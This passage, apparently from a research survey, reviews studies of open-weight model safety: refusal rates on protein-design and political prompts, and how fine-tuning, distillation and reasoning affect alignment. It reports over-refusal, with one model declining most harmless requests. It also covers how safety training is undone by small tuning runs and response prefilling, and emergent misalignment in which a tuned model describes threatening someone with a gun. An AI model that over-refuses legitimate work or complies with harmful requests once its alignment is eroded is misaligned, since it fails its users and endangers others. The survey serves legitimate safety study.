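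The US models ran with the safeguards their developers add around them, including classifiers that block certain requests, while the Chinese models ran without any. This realistically compares an American service with a self-hosted Chinese model, but it does not isolate what post-training did to the weights.

### Refusals from 0.1% to 94.6% on the same prompts

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found no pattern of Chinese models refusing less than American models, which suggests that Chinese models are not simply more permissive. They gave 19 open and closed models 141 requests for help with protein design, five times each, and three judge models classified the responses. The requests come in groups of three that set the same task for different targets: a harmless human protein, a target from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a target from an organism under the strictest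 controls. The researchers call requests of the third kind dual-use because such work can serve both research and harm.

They also wrote 15 explicitly harmful requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. The table gives refusal rates for eight of the open-weight models.

| Model | Harmless target (%) | Dual-use target (%) | All 141 requests (%) | Explicitly harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
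| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 48.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 3.3 | 73.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 from China and Llama 3.3 70B from the United States, have the highest and lowest overall refusal rates among all 19 models. Neither distinguishes well between good and bad requests. Youden's $J$ measures this ability as the refusal rate on requests a model should refuse minus the rate on requests it should answer. On the explicitly harmful and harmless-target requests, $J$ is $1.000-0.915=0.085$ for Kimi K2.6 and $0.893-0.004=0.889$ for NVIDIA's Nemotron. Nemotron refuses only 2.7% of the 141 requests but is much better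 at identifying the dangerous ones. Its $J$ is only 0.064 on the dual-use requests, but these have a legitimate research setting, so answering them is not clearly a mistake.

Country of origin did not predict refusals. On harmless targets, the median refusal rate was 4.3% for US models and 1.5% for Asian models, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.393). The test could easily have missed a moderate difference because it included only six Asian models and rates varied widely within both groups. Still, the gap between Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 shows that knowing a model is Chinese does little to predict its refusals in biology.

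The result for Kimi also conflicts with CAISI's findings. Weidener and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything and GLM-5 almost nothing, whereas CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models it tested, including Kimi K2.6. The evaluators used different questions and GLM versions, and they also ran the models differently. CAISI added no safeguards to Kimi, while Weidener and colleagues reached every model through a commercial API, so some of Kimi's refusals could have come from a provider's filter that blocked the request before the model answered.

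### Political questions and Chinese prompts

A model's origin matters much more for political questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, including ones about protests, dissidents and ethnic minorities. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The Llama and GPT models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

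The models also differed in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. An answer like this would not raise a model's unsafe rate, because it would be classed as harmless, or its over-refusal rate, because the model did not refuse.

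Chinese regulations that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu considered whether censored training text could explain the refusals instead. If it did, the same model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse somewhat more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse at answering. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, dates from before the regulations took effect. These results are consistent with developers deliberately restricting their models, but the study is observational and most of its models date from 2023.

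Newer models can behave very differently depending on the language. In a 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% for its answers in English. Developers tuning such a model for history, news or policy should test it in every language their users speak.

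Chinese-language safety tests show another large gap, between plain and disguised queries. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5 on 538 risky queries in Chinese and 8,877 disguised versions of them. Unsafe rates ranged from 0.93% to 3.35% on the plain queries and from 11.68% to 30.05% on the disguised ones. The models differed much more on the disguised queries, so testing only plain ones would make them look almost equally safe. These rates are not comparable with the English ones because "unsafe" is defined by an internal policy that the researchers have not published.

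### Why rankings disagree

Model rankings can depend on which judge labels the responses. Al Hasan and Biswas had Qwen 2.5 32B relabel all the responses that Llama 3.3 70B had judged. The two judges' results correlated almost perfectly for over-refusal (r = 0.990) but only weakly for harmful compliance (r = 0.356). On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. Most disagreements were over responses that gave partial help or included disclaimers.

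One of the two researchers then checked 50 responses on which the judges had disagreed, and reported siding with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. These numbers cannot both be right, because at most one of two disagreeing judges can match the human label, so the check does little to show which judge is better. Yang and colleagues compared seven judges on their disguised Chinese queries, and no judge was best at both catching unsafe responses and not flagging safe ones.

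System prompts can affect refusals even more than the choice of model family. Weidener and colleagues told every model to answer "as completely as possible", which may help explain why so many refused almost nothing. They then tried four other system prompts on 36 of the requests. Refusal rates for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro varied by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

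Rankings also become outdated quickly. V4 Pro has since replaced the DeepSeek models in CAISI's 2025 safety tests, and CAISI's 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covers capability and cost but not safeguards. Many of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, including Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, are several generations old.

### Where the differences come from

The clearest evidence for the role of post-training comes from models that share a base. Li and colleagues found large differences in safety between the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Next and of Qwen3 30B. Each pair starts from the same base model, so pretraining cannot explain the differences.

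Distillation, in which one model learns from another's responses, seems able to weaken a model's existing safety training. On AdvBench under one attack setting, Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 7.9% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 58.6% for DeepSeek's 70B Llama distillation. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek started from the closely related Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, but the large gap still fits the evidence from fine-tuning that refusals need their own training examples. However, distilled versions of Qwen3 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B resisted the same kind of attack better than the originals. Li and colleagues call the degradation systematic, but their results suggest that it depends on the starting model and the mix of training data.

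Reasoning has mixed effects too. Without an attack, it made Qwen3 models less safe but lowered GLM-4.5-Air's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 14.9% to 12.3%. It helped more against the strongest attacks, where gpt-oss-120b's unsafe rate on AdvBench fell from 35.2% without extended reasoning to zero with it. Li and colleagues credit reasoning for the strong results of the top three models they tested. But those models' developers also used different safety data and training methods, and in the Ministral 3 family the Instruct model was safer than the reasoning model.

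More published recipes like Olmo 3's would help separate these causes. If a developer withholds the base checkpoint, outsiders cannot measure how often the model refused before post-training or how much post-training changed its weights. They can still rank the finished model against others, but they can only guess at the reasons for its ranking.

### What developers disclose

Thinking Machines Lab has published more about safety testing than many developers of open-weight models. It released Inkling in July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence for others to customise. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests of dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful content in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested chemical, biological,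 nuclear and cyber risks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned Inkling to find out how dangerous it could become.

Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. A model can meet this relative standard while sharing those models' weaknesses. In its notes on *Inkling-NVFP4*, a version of the model, the company acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play. It advises developers to add separate moderation tools such as Llama Guard rather than rely on the model's refusals alone.

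The company says much less about training data. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it mentions only public internet content, public data repositories and third-party datasets. It is more specific about post-training. According to Sebastian Raschka's notes on the model, supervised fine-tuning used synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, and most of the remaining post-training compute went into reinforcement learning. Part of the alignment of Inkling, an American model, could therefore come from Kimi, a Chinese model, making the two similar in what they refuse and how they answer.

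Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, agent security or cyber capabilities, according to CAISI. DeepSeek says that some of the web pages it collected for its V3 base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it did not deliberately add such data in the final phase of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* points out that this disclosure does not separate pages DeepSeek crawled itself from existing public datasets. The V3 base model, like other recent base models, may therefore have learned some refusals from chatbot text.

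## Why does further tuning weaken alignment?

Fine-tuning trains a model to match new examples, and nothing in the loss function preserves the refusals it learned earlier. Even harmless data can therefore make an instruct model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The model may lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of its safety behaviour, and no single cause explains the damage.

### Harmless data, harmful answers

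The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. GPT-4 judged the model's responses to harmful requests before and after tuning. After one pass through the data, the share rated highly harmful rose from 0.3% to between 15.8% and 46.4%, depending on the learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update).

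| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% when Qi and colleagues tuned it through OpenAI's API. The damage came early in training. After five passes instead of one, the rate was lower for both models, at 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13.0% for Llama.

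Later experiments with newer models and less data often found much smaller effects. *Safety Offset Learning* reports results for two Llama 3 models and a Qwen3 model tuned on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Their average harmfulness on AdvBench was between 1.00 and 1.13, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). But AdvBench is an easy test. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the two Llama models scored about 1.7, though part of that may predate the tuning. Qi and colleagues also updated every weight in Llama 2 and used far more examples, so the contrast does not prove that newer models are better at keeping their alignment.

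### Is safety only a few tokens deep?

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. To measure this, take a harmful prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, and compare the instruct model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each position $t$ in the answer:

$$D_t=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{inst}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{inst}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

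The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 where the two models agree and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose that at the first position the instruct model gives probability 0.95 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.05 to one that opens an answer, while the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. Then $D_1$ is 1.34. A few words into the harmful answer, the instruct model might give 0.98 to the next word and 0.02 to an alternative, against 0.97 and 0.03 for the base model. The divergence there is only 0.002, because once the instruct model has started to answer, it continues much as the base model would.

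If alignment depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response, a small update can undo it. Nearly all responses in an ordinary instruction dataset start by answering, so each example makes the model slightly less likely to open with a refusal, and it has little tendency to refuse later. A model with deeper alignment could still stop after starting a harmful answer. If it had a 10% chance of stopping at each of the next 20 tokens, it would get through all 20 only 12% of the time.

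Several findings support the idea that the opening of a response matters most. In their token comparison, Lin and colleagues found that the differences between Llama 2 and its chat version cluster early in the response. Qi and colleagues reported in a 2025 follow-up that safety alignment can concentrate on the first few output tokens. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites that finding and also tests the effect of the opening directly. On StrongREJECT, a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.09 when it wrote its whole response and 0.59 when the response already began with words of agreement.

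Llama 3's safety is shallow by this test, but its score barely changed after further tuning on 400 harmless conversations, moving from 0.11 to 0.12. Shallow alignment may be easy to undo, but further tuning does not always weaken it.

### Safety that vanished after 400 conversations

The same tuning destroyed safety in models where it looked deeper. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* started with a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests. It trained a LoRA adapter on this model for up to 50 steps, using probes as the training signal. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, and these probes read harmfulness. Some versions used one probe and others used 16. The paper either kept updating the probes during training or retrained them from scratch after each step.

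The version with 16 continuously updated probes scored 0.07 when its response began with words of agreement, far below Llama 3's 0.59. The table shows how the harmless conversations affected it and two of the other versions.

| Model | Before tuning | After harmless tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 16 probes, continuously updated | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| One probe, retrained | 0.08 | 0.91 |
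| 16 probes, retrained | 0.26 | 0.88 |

These are average harmfulness scores on 40 prompts, so 0.83 does not mean that 83% of responses were harmful. The fall in safety is still clear, and it shows that staying safe throughout a response is different from staying safe after further training, though "deep" can describe both. A model may do the first even if the next round of training easily overrides the weight change that made it safe.

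The researchers suggest that the small adapter update was the weak point, but they did not test this. The models they compared also differed in other ways. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse, whereas the probe-trained models almost never refused explicitly. They changed the subject, gave a useless imitation of the requested help or produced broken text. Training on four hundred coherent, helpful conversations directly discourages broken text. The underlying model had also lost its original refusals, so it could not revert to them.

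Llama 3's own safety also has limits. When a fifth of the 400 conversations were harmful, its score rose to 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the version with 16 continuously updated probes. Anyone who adds safety with a late, light method should test it again after the next round of tuning, because a good score beforehand is weak evidence that the safety will last.

### Does it matter if the tuning data resembles the safety data?

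The content of the tuning data may also matter. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety fails more easily when the new examples resemble those used in safety training. They reasoned that safety learned from a narrow range of examples overfits to that range, so further training in the same range disrupts it.

To test this, they did the safety training themselves, teaching the Llama 2 7B base model to follow instructions with a mix of 52,000 conversations and added safety examples. For each later tuning dataset, they ranked the safety examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the new data. They trained separate models with the 5,000 most similar safety examples, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. They then tuned the models on either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of messenger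 chats with summaries. The table gives the share of responses that a moderation model judged unsafe.

| Safety examples | Before tuning (%) | After Alpaca (%) | After SAMSum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| 5,000 random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| All, about 7,700 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

Alignment weakens more when the safety data is similar to the later tuning data, as expected, but the difference is small. Even with the least similar safety data, tuning on Alpaca raised the unsafe rate from 6.7% to 39.7%. The final rate was only 5 points higher with the most similar data. The number of safety examples mattered more, since using all of them lowered the final rate to 32.3%.

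Hsiung and colleagues report gaps of up to 10.33 points between model versions trained on similar and dissimilar safety data. After tuning on SAMSum, the two versions of Llama 2 13B had rates of 80.3% and 70.0%, but they already differed by 6.3 points on average before tuning, so tuning added about 4 points. A gap of the same size in the 7B model, found when the researchers mixed extra safety examples into Alpaca, is more persuasive because the two versions started almost level.

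Other results do not fit the pattern. With only 1,000 safety examples, the 7B model was less safe after fine-tuning on Alpaca when the examples were chosen at random (56.3%) than when they were the most similar (48.3%). Differences of a few points may therefore be noise.

How varied the tuning data is may matter more than how closely it resembles the safety data. Hsiung and colleagues tuned the 7B model that had seen all the safety examples on just 100 harmless Alpaca examples that shared one question format. Its unsafe rate reached 69.7%, more than twice the rate after the full Alpaca set and higher than the 64.0% after 100 openly harmful examples. Datasets for specialist tasks often use a single format, so a small one could be risky even if its content is harmless. The number of passes through the data may also have contributed, since small datasets usually get more.

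### Training against the model's own refusals

A tuning example can also conflict with what the model would have said. Suppose an aligned model refuses a harmless question about household poisons, and the training data pairs that question with sensible safety advice. Training on even this harmless answer teaches the model to help where it would have refused. The central claim of *Safety Offset Learning* is that the model can then start helping with requests it ought to refuse.

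The researchers tested the claim with four sets of 100 harmless requests. Every set had the same answers, but the requests were worded so that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused them at different rates before tuning. Sets with initial refusal rates of 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% led to AdvBench harmfulness scores after tuning of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. With the original wording of the requests, the score was 1.00. Since the answers never changed, the difference must come from the requests and how the model initially responded to them.

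Tuning on harmless requests that the model initially refuses may do little damage if the model can learn to treat them as a special case. In one pair of datasets, the model initially refused 94% and 91% of the harmless requests. One dataset had a simple regularity that let the model recognise its requests, and after tuning on it the attack success rate was 5%. The other had no such regularity, and the rate was 69%. The model seems to learn a narrow exception if it can, and otherwise a general willingness to answer. The researchers ran each condition only once, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

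In the main experiment, 1,000 examples of this kind raised harmfulness on AdvBench to between 2.08 and 2.82 in three models. Ordinary Alpaca examples left it close to 1, and openly harmful examples raised it to between 4.59 and 4.74. A safety classifier had flagged none of the 1,000 examples, so screening a dataset's content would miss this risk. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% before tuning, which shows that tuning changed how it handled harmful requests and did not cause a general collapse.

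The attack success rates should be interpreted cautiously because they come from keyword matching. In one series, the rate reached 94% while average harmfulness was only 2.47 out of 5, so many of the responses counted as successful attacks must have avoided refusing without giving much real help.

This account explains the damage from deliberately chosen data better than the damage from Alpaca. Aligned models already answer nearly all ordinary Alpaca requests, so training on them replaces few refusals. The account fits better in fields where models refuse too many harmless requests. Kimi K2.6, for example, refused more than 90% of harmless protein-design requests in tests by Weidener and colleagues. A laboratory that tuned it to answer them would be training against many of its refusals, and might weaken the ones it wanted to keep. A simple precaution is to run the model on the new prompts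 before tuning and count how many it refuses.

### How much of the damage comes from poor settings?

Qi and colleagues' results suggest that batch size and learning rate matter a great deal. Adam, the most common optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at every update, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. A batch of 16 needs eight times as many updates as a batch of 128 to cover the same data, and the higher learning rate in their table is 2.5 times the lower one. Switching from the larger batch and lower learning rate to the smaller batch and higher learning rate raises the ceiling 20-fold, and the rate of highly harmful answers rose from 16.1% to 46.4%.

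*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps well cut unsafe responses in Llama models from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. The tuning data came from Alpaca and two similar datasets, Dolly and ORCA. The paper concludes that safety problems after tuning often come from poor optimisation choices rather than an unavoidable trade-off. It counted unsafe responses by keyword matching, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change.

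Cautious settings do not protect every model. *DataRx* (2026) reports that Mistral, which had the weakest initial safety of the models tested, still lost a substantial amount of it at a learning rate of 0.00002. Higher rates generally produced better accuracy on the new task, so cautious settings may reduce performance. *DataRx* suggests that earlier studies underestimated the risk because they used such settings on models with strong safety training.

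Data and settings both contribute to the weakening, because the data determines the direction in which training moves the weights and the settings determine how far they move. A low learning rate is the easiest precaution to try, but even in the best run that Qi and colleagues report, Llama 2 gave highly harmful answers more than 40 times as often as it did before tuning.

### When narrow training spreads

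A model that loses its refusals becomes more willing to help with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated, harmless prompts. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after they tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to express hostility to humans in ordinary conversations.

Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the effect in 12 open-weight models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, so that they could distinguish the effect of insecure code from that of tuning in general. They then compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship when tuned on secure code,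 but described threatening the person with a gun when tuned on insecure code.

Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned in both training runs. Three more did in one run. In these seven runs, the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in all seven, while keeping at least 90% of the new skill in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, so some of these checkpoints may still have been misaligned to a lesser degree.

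Early stopping worked much less well when models were trained on harmful medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the new skill. The paper attributes the difference to the close relation between reckless medical advice and the test questions about safety and harm. By a strict definition, some of this misalignment is not emergent, because the model is only repeating what it learned.

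Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, apply such a definition by excluding test prompts from the same field as the training data. They tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score for each behaviour is

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}$$

where $r_b$ is the rate of behaviour $b$, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the tuned one. A rise from 20% to 60% scores $0.4/0.8=0.5$, or half of the possible increase.

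Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, and six of the eight models scored about 0.2 or higher. The effect looks far more common here than in the "two of 12" result, but much of the difference comes from the training data. Insecure code was only one of the 13 datasets, and models trained on it gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the original eight questions used to detect emergent misalignment. Ministral's high score may also partly reflect damage to its abilities, since its scores on standard benchmarks fell by 6.7 points.

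Schreiber and Goldstein found a stronger effect in larger models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the effect. Both findings could be right for the models tested, because the second study included no model above 70 billion parameters and the first found a consistent effect from code only above 200 billion. Small models can also be affected, since Qwen3-8B scored 0.236.

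The most useful result for someone with harmless data comes from the controls, in which Domingues and colleagues tuned the models on the same prompts with good answers. Misalignment scores stayed near zero. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to need bad examples, although refusals can weaken without them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. Tuning models on chemistry answers from an online forum caused some broad misalignment even with the highest-voted answers, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

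Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that better training schedules may not always prevent the problem. They tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the task equally well. In most cases, misalignment grew as the training loss fell, so stopping early in those cases would reduce misalignment, but the model would also learn less of the task.

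### Does a tuned model still follow instructions?

Most of this research concerns safety, and the evidence on instruction alignment is thinner. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how much a model's performance depends on the wording of an instruction. If $M(\theta,I_k)$ is the score of a model with weights $\theta$ under instruction $I_k$, its sensitivity is the standard deviation over $K$ wordings of the same task:

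$$S(\theta)=\operatorname{Std}_{k=1,\dots,K}\,M(\theta,I_k)$$

Choi tuned three Qwen3 instruct models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction, and then tested them with ten new wordings. Every wording asks for the same thing, so a low value is good in this test. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the model ranked passages. Choi repeated the experiment with a short training instruction and a more detailed one.

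| Model | Sensitivity before | After short instruction | After detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Tuning cut the two smaller models' sensitivity to wording by 54% to 71%. Before tuning, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. The 8B model was already steady, and neither of its changes was statistically significant. But the difference between its two tuned versions was significant, so the choice of training instruction can affect how sensitive a model is to other wordings.

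The measurement method also matters. On a second task, judging whether products match a search, the 8B model's sensitivity seemed to rise after tuning when measured from its written answers. The rise disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers instead.

A model that had learned to judge relevance regardless of the prompt would also score almost the same under all ten wordings, so steadier scores do not prove that a model still follows its instructions. Testing that would require instructions that change the task, such as asking the model to summarise the passage instead of judging it.

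## Should tuning start from the base or the instruct model?

The answer depends mainly on what post-training follows the domain training. If a full round follows, the starting point makes little difference to capability. If none follows, the base model is the better start for long training on raw domain text, because such training erodes an instruct model's ability to follow instructions. The developer can then add instruction following by adding the weight difference between the published instruct and base models to the tuned model. This works well for closely related models, but most research on it measures knowledge and instruction following, not refusals.

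### Three routes

| Route | Data needed | Training needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune the instruct model | Domain data | One domain run | Instruction following and refusals weaken |
| Tune the base model, then post-train it | Domain data plus instruction, preference and safety data | A domain run and all of post-training | The new post-training is worse than the original |
| Train the base model, then add the weight difference | Domain data and a published base and instruct pair | One domain run | The two weight changes do not combine well |

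Repeating post-training is by far the most expensive option. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) puts the data behind the Llama 3 instruct model at 10 million hand-annotated examples, and notes that the developers of Llama and Qwen do not share their instruction data. An outsider can therefore repeat Olmo 3's post-training but not Llama's. Whoever repeats post-training also becomes responsible for the model's safety.

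Instruction tuning takes time even at a modest scale. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 409,593 instruction examples, which took 18 hours and 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. Merging the medical model with an existing instruct model in nine different proportions took 40 minutes on the same GPU.

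### When full post-training follows

*Intern-S1* (2025) describes a science model that Shanghai AI Laboratory built by training Qwen3 on another 5 trillion tokens and then post-training it. To choose a starting point, the developers fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of a small model, each with and without continued pretraining first. The instruct version scored higher only on the coding benchmark.

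The developers suggest that most post-training brings out abilities the base model already has, so any later post-training can bring them out again. Coding may be an exception because the original post-training taught the model something new. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the evidence that much of an assistant's behaviour is already present in the base model.

They also measured output diversity, which matters for reinforcement learning because if all of a model's attempts at a problem score the same, none beats the average and there is nothing to reinforce. They used entropy, $H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability that the next token is $v$. On a set of mathematics prompts, entropy was 0.19 for the fine-tuned base model and 0.15 for an instruct model that had gone through continued pretraining and fine-tuning. With natural logarithms and only two possible tokens,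 these values would correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 96.5% for the more likely token.

The gap is small and may not come from the starting point, since only the instruct model had the extra pretraining. Both models had also gone through fine-tuning, which by itself narrows a model's answers. In the developers' experience, adjusting the reinforcement learning settings can usually make up for a difference of this size.

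### Adding the weight difference

A developer who cannot repeat post-training can reuse the result of someone else's:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{domain}} + (W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Here $W_{\text{domain}}$ is the base model after domain training. Suppose one weight is 0.20 in the base model, 0.28 in the instruct model and 0.23 after domain training. The new value is $0.23+(0.28-0.20)=0.31$. Suppose another weight is −0.10 in the base model, −0.14 in the instruct model and −0.05 after domain training. Its new value is $-0.05+(-0.04)=-0.09$, close to its base value, because the two kinds of training pushed it in opposite directions.

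The same sum can be written as $W_{\text{instruct}} + (W_{\text{domain}} - W_{\text{base}})$, so adding post-training to a domain model is the same operation as adding domain training to an instruct model, although researchers use different names for them.

In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) credit two 2024 papers with pioneering the approach. Huang and colleagues called the difference a chat vector and used it to add instruction following to models trained further on a new language. Fleshman and Van Durme's RE-Adapt did much the same for models adapted to a new domain.

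Jindal and colleagues, who call the difference an instruction residual, compared this approach with training the instruct model directly. They trained the Llama 3 8B base and instruct models on up to 1 billion tokens from a collection of about 2 million recent news articles. The table shows the results at 1 billion tokens. IFEval counts the prompts for which the model met every constraint.

| Llama 3 8B model | IFEval (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K, any format (%) | GSM8K, strict format (%) |
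|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct | 35.3 | 63.8 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Instruct, trained on news | 22.6 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 55.4 |
| Base, trained on news, plus difference | 37.5 | 67.5 | 73.2 | 49.5 |

Training on news cut the instruct model's IFEval score by more than a third, and the drop grew with the number of tokens. The model built by addition scored slightly higher than the original instruct model on IFEval and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But it did worst of the three when GSM8K answers had to be in the expected format, partly because training on news had already made the base model less likely to use that format. Jindal and colleagues did not test the models with questions about the news itself, so their results don't show how much the models learned from it.

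### Learning one invented document

In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model keeps new knowledge after an instruct model's weight changes are added to it. They trained the Llama 3.1 base models on a document they wrote about "Dr. Fantasy", a fictional neuroscientist. They then added the difference between Llama 3.1's instruct and base weights, and asked the resulting models 60 questions about the document.

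| Benchmark | 8B instruct | 8B domain + difference | 70B instruct | 70B domain + difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented document | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| IFEval | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |

Both models answered 46 of the 60 questions correctly, according to a Llama judge that could see the document. They also followed instructions as well as the published instruct models did, but the 8B model lost about 9 points in coding and 11 in tool use.

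This very small test of domain training used at most about half a million tokens, all from one short text, so the base model probably changed very little. The instruct models' zero scores were expected, since nobody outside the experiment had seen the document. Cao and colleagues did not train an instruct model directly on the document, so the experiment shows that addition can work but not that it works better than direct training, the simplest alternative.

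### Moving post-training to a new version

The same arithmetic can carry post-training from one version of a model to the next. Cao and colleagues added the difference between Llama 3's instruct and base weights to the Llama 3.1 base model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. In both studies, the resulting 8B model slightly outscored Meta's Llama 3.1 instruct model on IFEval, 72.3 to 71.5 in one and 83.3 to 80.5 in the other.

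It scored only about 29 or 30 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 50 for Meta's model. We would expect this if the difference carries only what the older post-training taught. In the other direction, adding the Llama 3.1 difference to the Llama 3 base model produced a MATH score of 44.7, well above the 28.8 of Llama 3's own instruct model.

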